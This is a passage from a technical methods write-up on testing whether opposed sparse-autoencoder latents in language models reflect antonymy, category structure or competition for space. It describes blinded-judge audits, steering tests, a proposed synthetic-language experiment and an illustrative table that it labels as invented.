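Stopping in the middle could also mean that the model has only partly processed the negation. Comparing the result with "alive" and "dead" helps check this, since a model that processes negation poorly should fall short for both pairs. The test is less reliable for words like "happy", because people sometimes say "not happy" as a polite way of saying "unhappy".

### Step 6: Do blinded judges name the contrast?

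The audit by Wieciech and colleagues is designed for whole dictionaries, but a researcher with a single pair can use a simpler version. The researcher hides the pair among 19 random pairings of latents that fire equally often and asks judges which of the 20 shows the clearest opposition. A judge who guesses will pick the right pair 5 percent of the time. The judges also need an option for two sides that share a subject without being opposites, or they may call Monday and Tuesday opposites.

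A claim about a dictionary requires more pairs. If 5 percent of antipodal pairs were opposites, a sample of 30 pairs would have a 21 percent chance of containing no opposites, and a sample of 60 would have about a 5 percent chance. These figures assume that judges never miss an opposition, so real samples should be larger.

The labels need a separate check, because both judges can agree on a wrong description. For pairs of latents with a high association, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* used a language model to mark which texts contained each labelled property, then recalculated the association from those marks. The same check works for exclusion. If latents labelled "recipe" and "baseball" exclude each other but the marks for those two properties do not, at least one of the labels is wrong.

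### Step 7: Does intervention work both ways?

Pushing in opposite directions should produce opposite effects, and should do so more consistently than pushes of the same length along random directions. The sign-consistency score measures this, but the researcher also has to read or classify the text the model writes when pushed each way.

A latent can track a variable accurately and still fail this test. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on artificial languages with grammars they wrote. In a language of arithmetic expressions, they found a latent that fired exactly when one more expression was needed to complete the sequence. They fixed it at its largest absolute value, at the negative of that value and at zero. The model still wrote the correct number of expressions in every example they show. Fixing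 a latent for adjectives in a simple English-like language also had essentially no visible effect.

Failing this test is weak evidence about meaning, because the model may represent the same information in other directions, or the latent may respond to a by-product of the computation. If the test succeeds and the expected content appears at each end of the line, that is stronger evidence that the model uses the line as a scale.

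### An experiment with synthetic text

In natural text, a researcher can't change how often "hot" and "cold" occur together without changing what people write about. An artificial language removes this obstacle.

In the language proposed here, invented words describe each object's hidden temperature. One word marks the high end of the scale, another the low end, and a few others the values between. Later sentences depend on the numerical temperature, for instance when mixing two objects gives an intermediate value. Another, equally frequent pair of words marks two unrelated properties with separate consequences.

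For each pair, the researcher then sets how often the two words occur in the same text. In one condition they never do, and in the other, half of the texts containing each word also contain its partner, with the two words always describing different objects. The table gives the predictions for the network's own directions, assuming that each pair forms a set of only two categories.

| Pair | Antonymy | Categories | Competition |
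|---|---|---|---|
| Ends of a scale, never together | Opposite | Opposite | Opposite in narrow networks |
| Ends of a scale, often together | Opposite | Not opposite | Not opposite |
| Unrelated, never together | Not opposite | Opposite | Opposite in narrow networks |
| Unrelated, often together | Not opposite | Not opposite | Not opposite |

The tests in the two middle rows distinguish meaning from co-occurrence, and varying the width distinguishes categories from competition. Measuring each word's direction relative to a separate sample of texts that contain neither word avoids the midpoint problem. Assigning the invented words at random in each run rules out effects of spelling. Training ordinary and signed SAEs on the same activations tests the by-product account, which predicts antipodal latents even where the two words' directions in the network are not opposed.

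The experiment separates how often two words appear together from the other patterns in text that make them the ends of a scale. It cannot separate meaning from all statistics of text, because a language model learns only from text.

Existing work covers parts of this design. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* comes closest. It studies known word features with realistic co-occurrence, and networks that learn maps and circles without any co-occurrence. But these are separate networks trained on different tasks, so nobody has varied both factors for the same features. Menon and colleagues used real transformers, text and known variables, but did not vary co-occurrence. Wieciech and colleagues fed their planted axes straight into the SAE, so no network learned where to put them.

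*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a useful null case, with 16,384 artificial features in 768 dimensions and firing rates from 0.05 to 40 percent. 10,880 of the features belong to 128 family trees in which siblings never fire together. The feature directions are random and then adjusted to be closer to perpendicular, so the exclusion doesn't affect the geometry. Any antipodal latents in an SAE trained on this data must therefore come from the SAE. Dorrell's theorem gives little reason to expect sign splitting in this data, since every feature is off more than half the time.

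Running the tests on such data first would show how often they give false positives. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) evaluates existing measures of SAE quality in the same way, by checking whether their scores track the true quality of SAEs trained on synthetic features. One standard score in these benchmarks ignores the sign of the cosine when matching latents to features, so it would need to be changed for use here.

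### Three constructed pairs

The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the procedure for a sample of a billion tokens. "Against chance" is the observed count divided by the expected count.

| Test | Hot and cold | Monday and Tuesday | Cooking and baseball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens on which each fires | 50,000 | 100,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Co-firings, observed and expected | 40 and 2.5 | 50 and 10 | 20 and 4,000 |
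| Shared sentences against chance | 10 | 20 | 0.05 |
| Co-firings in a shared domain against chance | 0.016 (temperature) | 0.01 (schedules) | 0.9 (food at baseball grounds) |
| Signed SAE | One latent for both | A latent for each day | One latent for both |
| Cosine in a narrow and a wide model | −0.95 and −0.94 | −0.20 and −0.17 | −0.92 and −0.05 |
| Intermediate cases | "Lukewarm" near the middle of the line | "Wednesday" far from the line | None in order |
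| Judges' verdict | Opposites | Same subject | Unrelated |
| Subtracting the first | Cold things | Other days | Baseball, in the narrow model only |

The hot and cold features fit the antonymy account. They fire together more often than expected over the whole sample, but not within texts about temperature, so the whole-sample result alone would be misleading.

Monday and Tuesday fit the category account because their cosine is close to −1/6, the value expected for seven evenly separated categories. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* notes that language models have been found to arrange the days in a circle. If this network did the same, Monday and Tuesday would have a cosine of +0.62, and Monday's lowest cosines would be −0.90, with Thursday and Friday. A search for antipodal pairs might then return Monday and Thursday, which nobody considers opposites.

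Cooking and baseball fit the competition account. The signed SAE merges them just as it merges hot and cold, so that test alone can't distinguish the two pairs. They differ in their domains, their results in the wider model and their intermediate cases.

### When the results are mixed

In practice, few pairs will pass or fail every test. If a true pair of opposites has an 80 percent chance of passing each of seven independent tests, it will pass all seven only 21 percent of the time. Requiring a pair to pass all seven would therefore reject most true opposites.

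Passing one test is also weak evidence of opposition if opposites are rare. Suppose that 1.5 percent of pairs are opposites, the rate in the blinded audit, and that a test passes 90 percent of opposites and 10 percent of other pairs. A pair that passes one test has a 12 percent chance of being an opposite. The chance rises to 55 percent if it passes two such tests and 92 percent if it passes three. This calculation assumes that the tests' errors are independent. But the tests using midpoints, new word pairs and interventions all rely on the same estimated line, so a mistake in that line could affect all three.

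Mixed results can also be correct, because two explanations may both be true of one pair. This can happen when an SAE splits a genuine axis, and also when competition and antonymy combine. A narrow network might put "hot" and "cold" on one line to save space, and its later layers might then use that line as a scale. The pair would pass the midpoint test in the narrow network but separate in a wider one.

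None of the seven tests separates the antonymy account from the category account for pairs like "dead" and "alive" or "odd" and "even", which fit both. These pairs have no neutral middle to probe, "not alive" means "dead" on either account, and both accounts predict opposed directions at every width.
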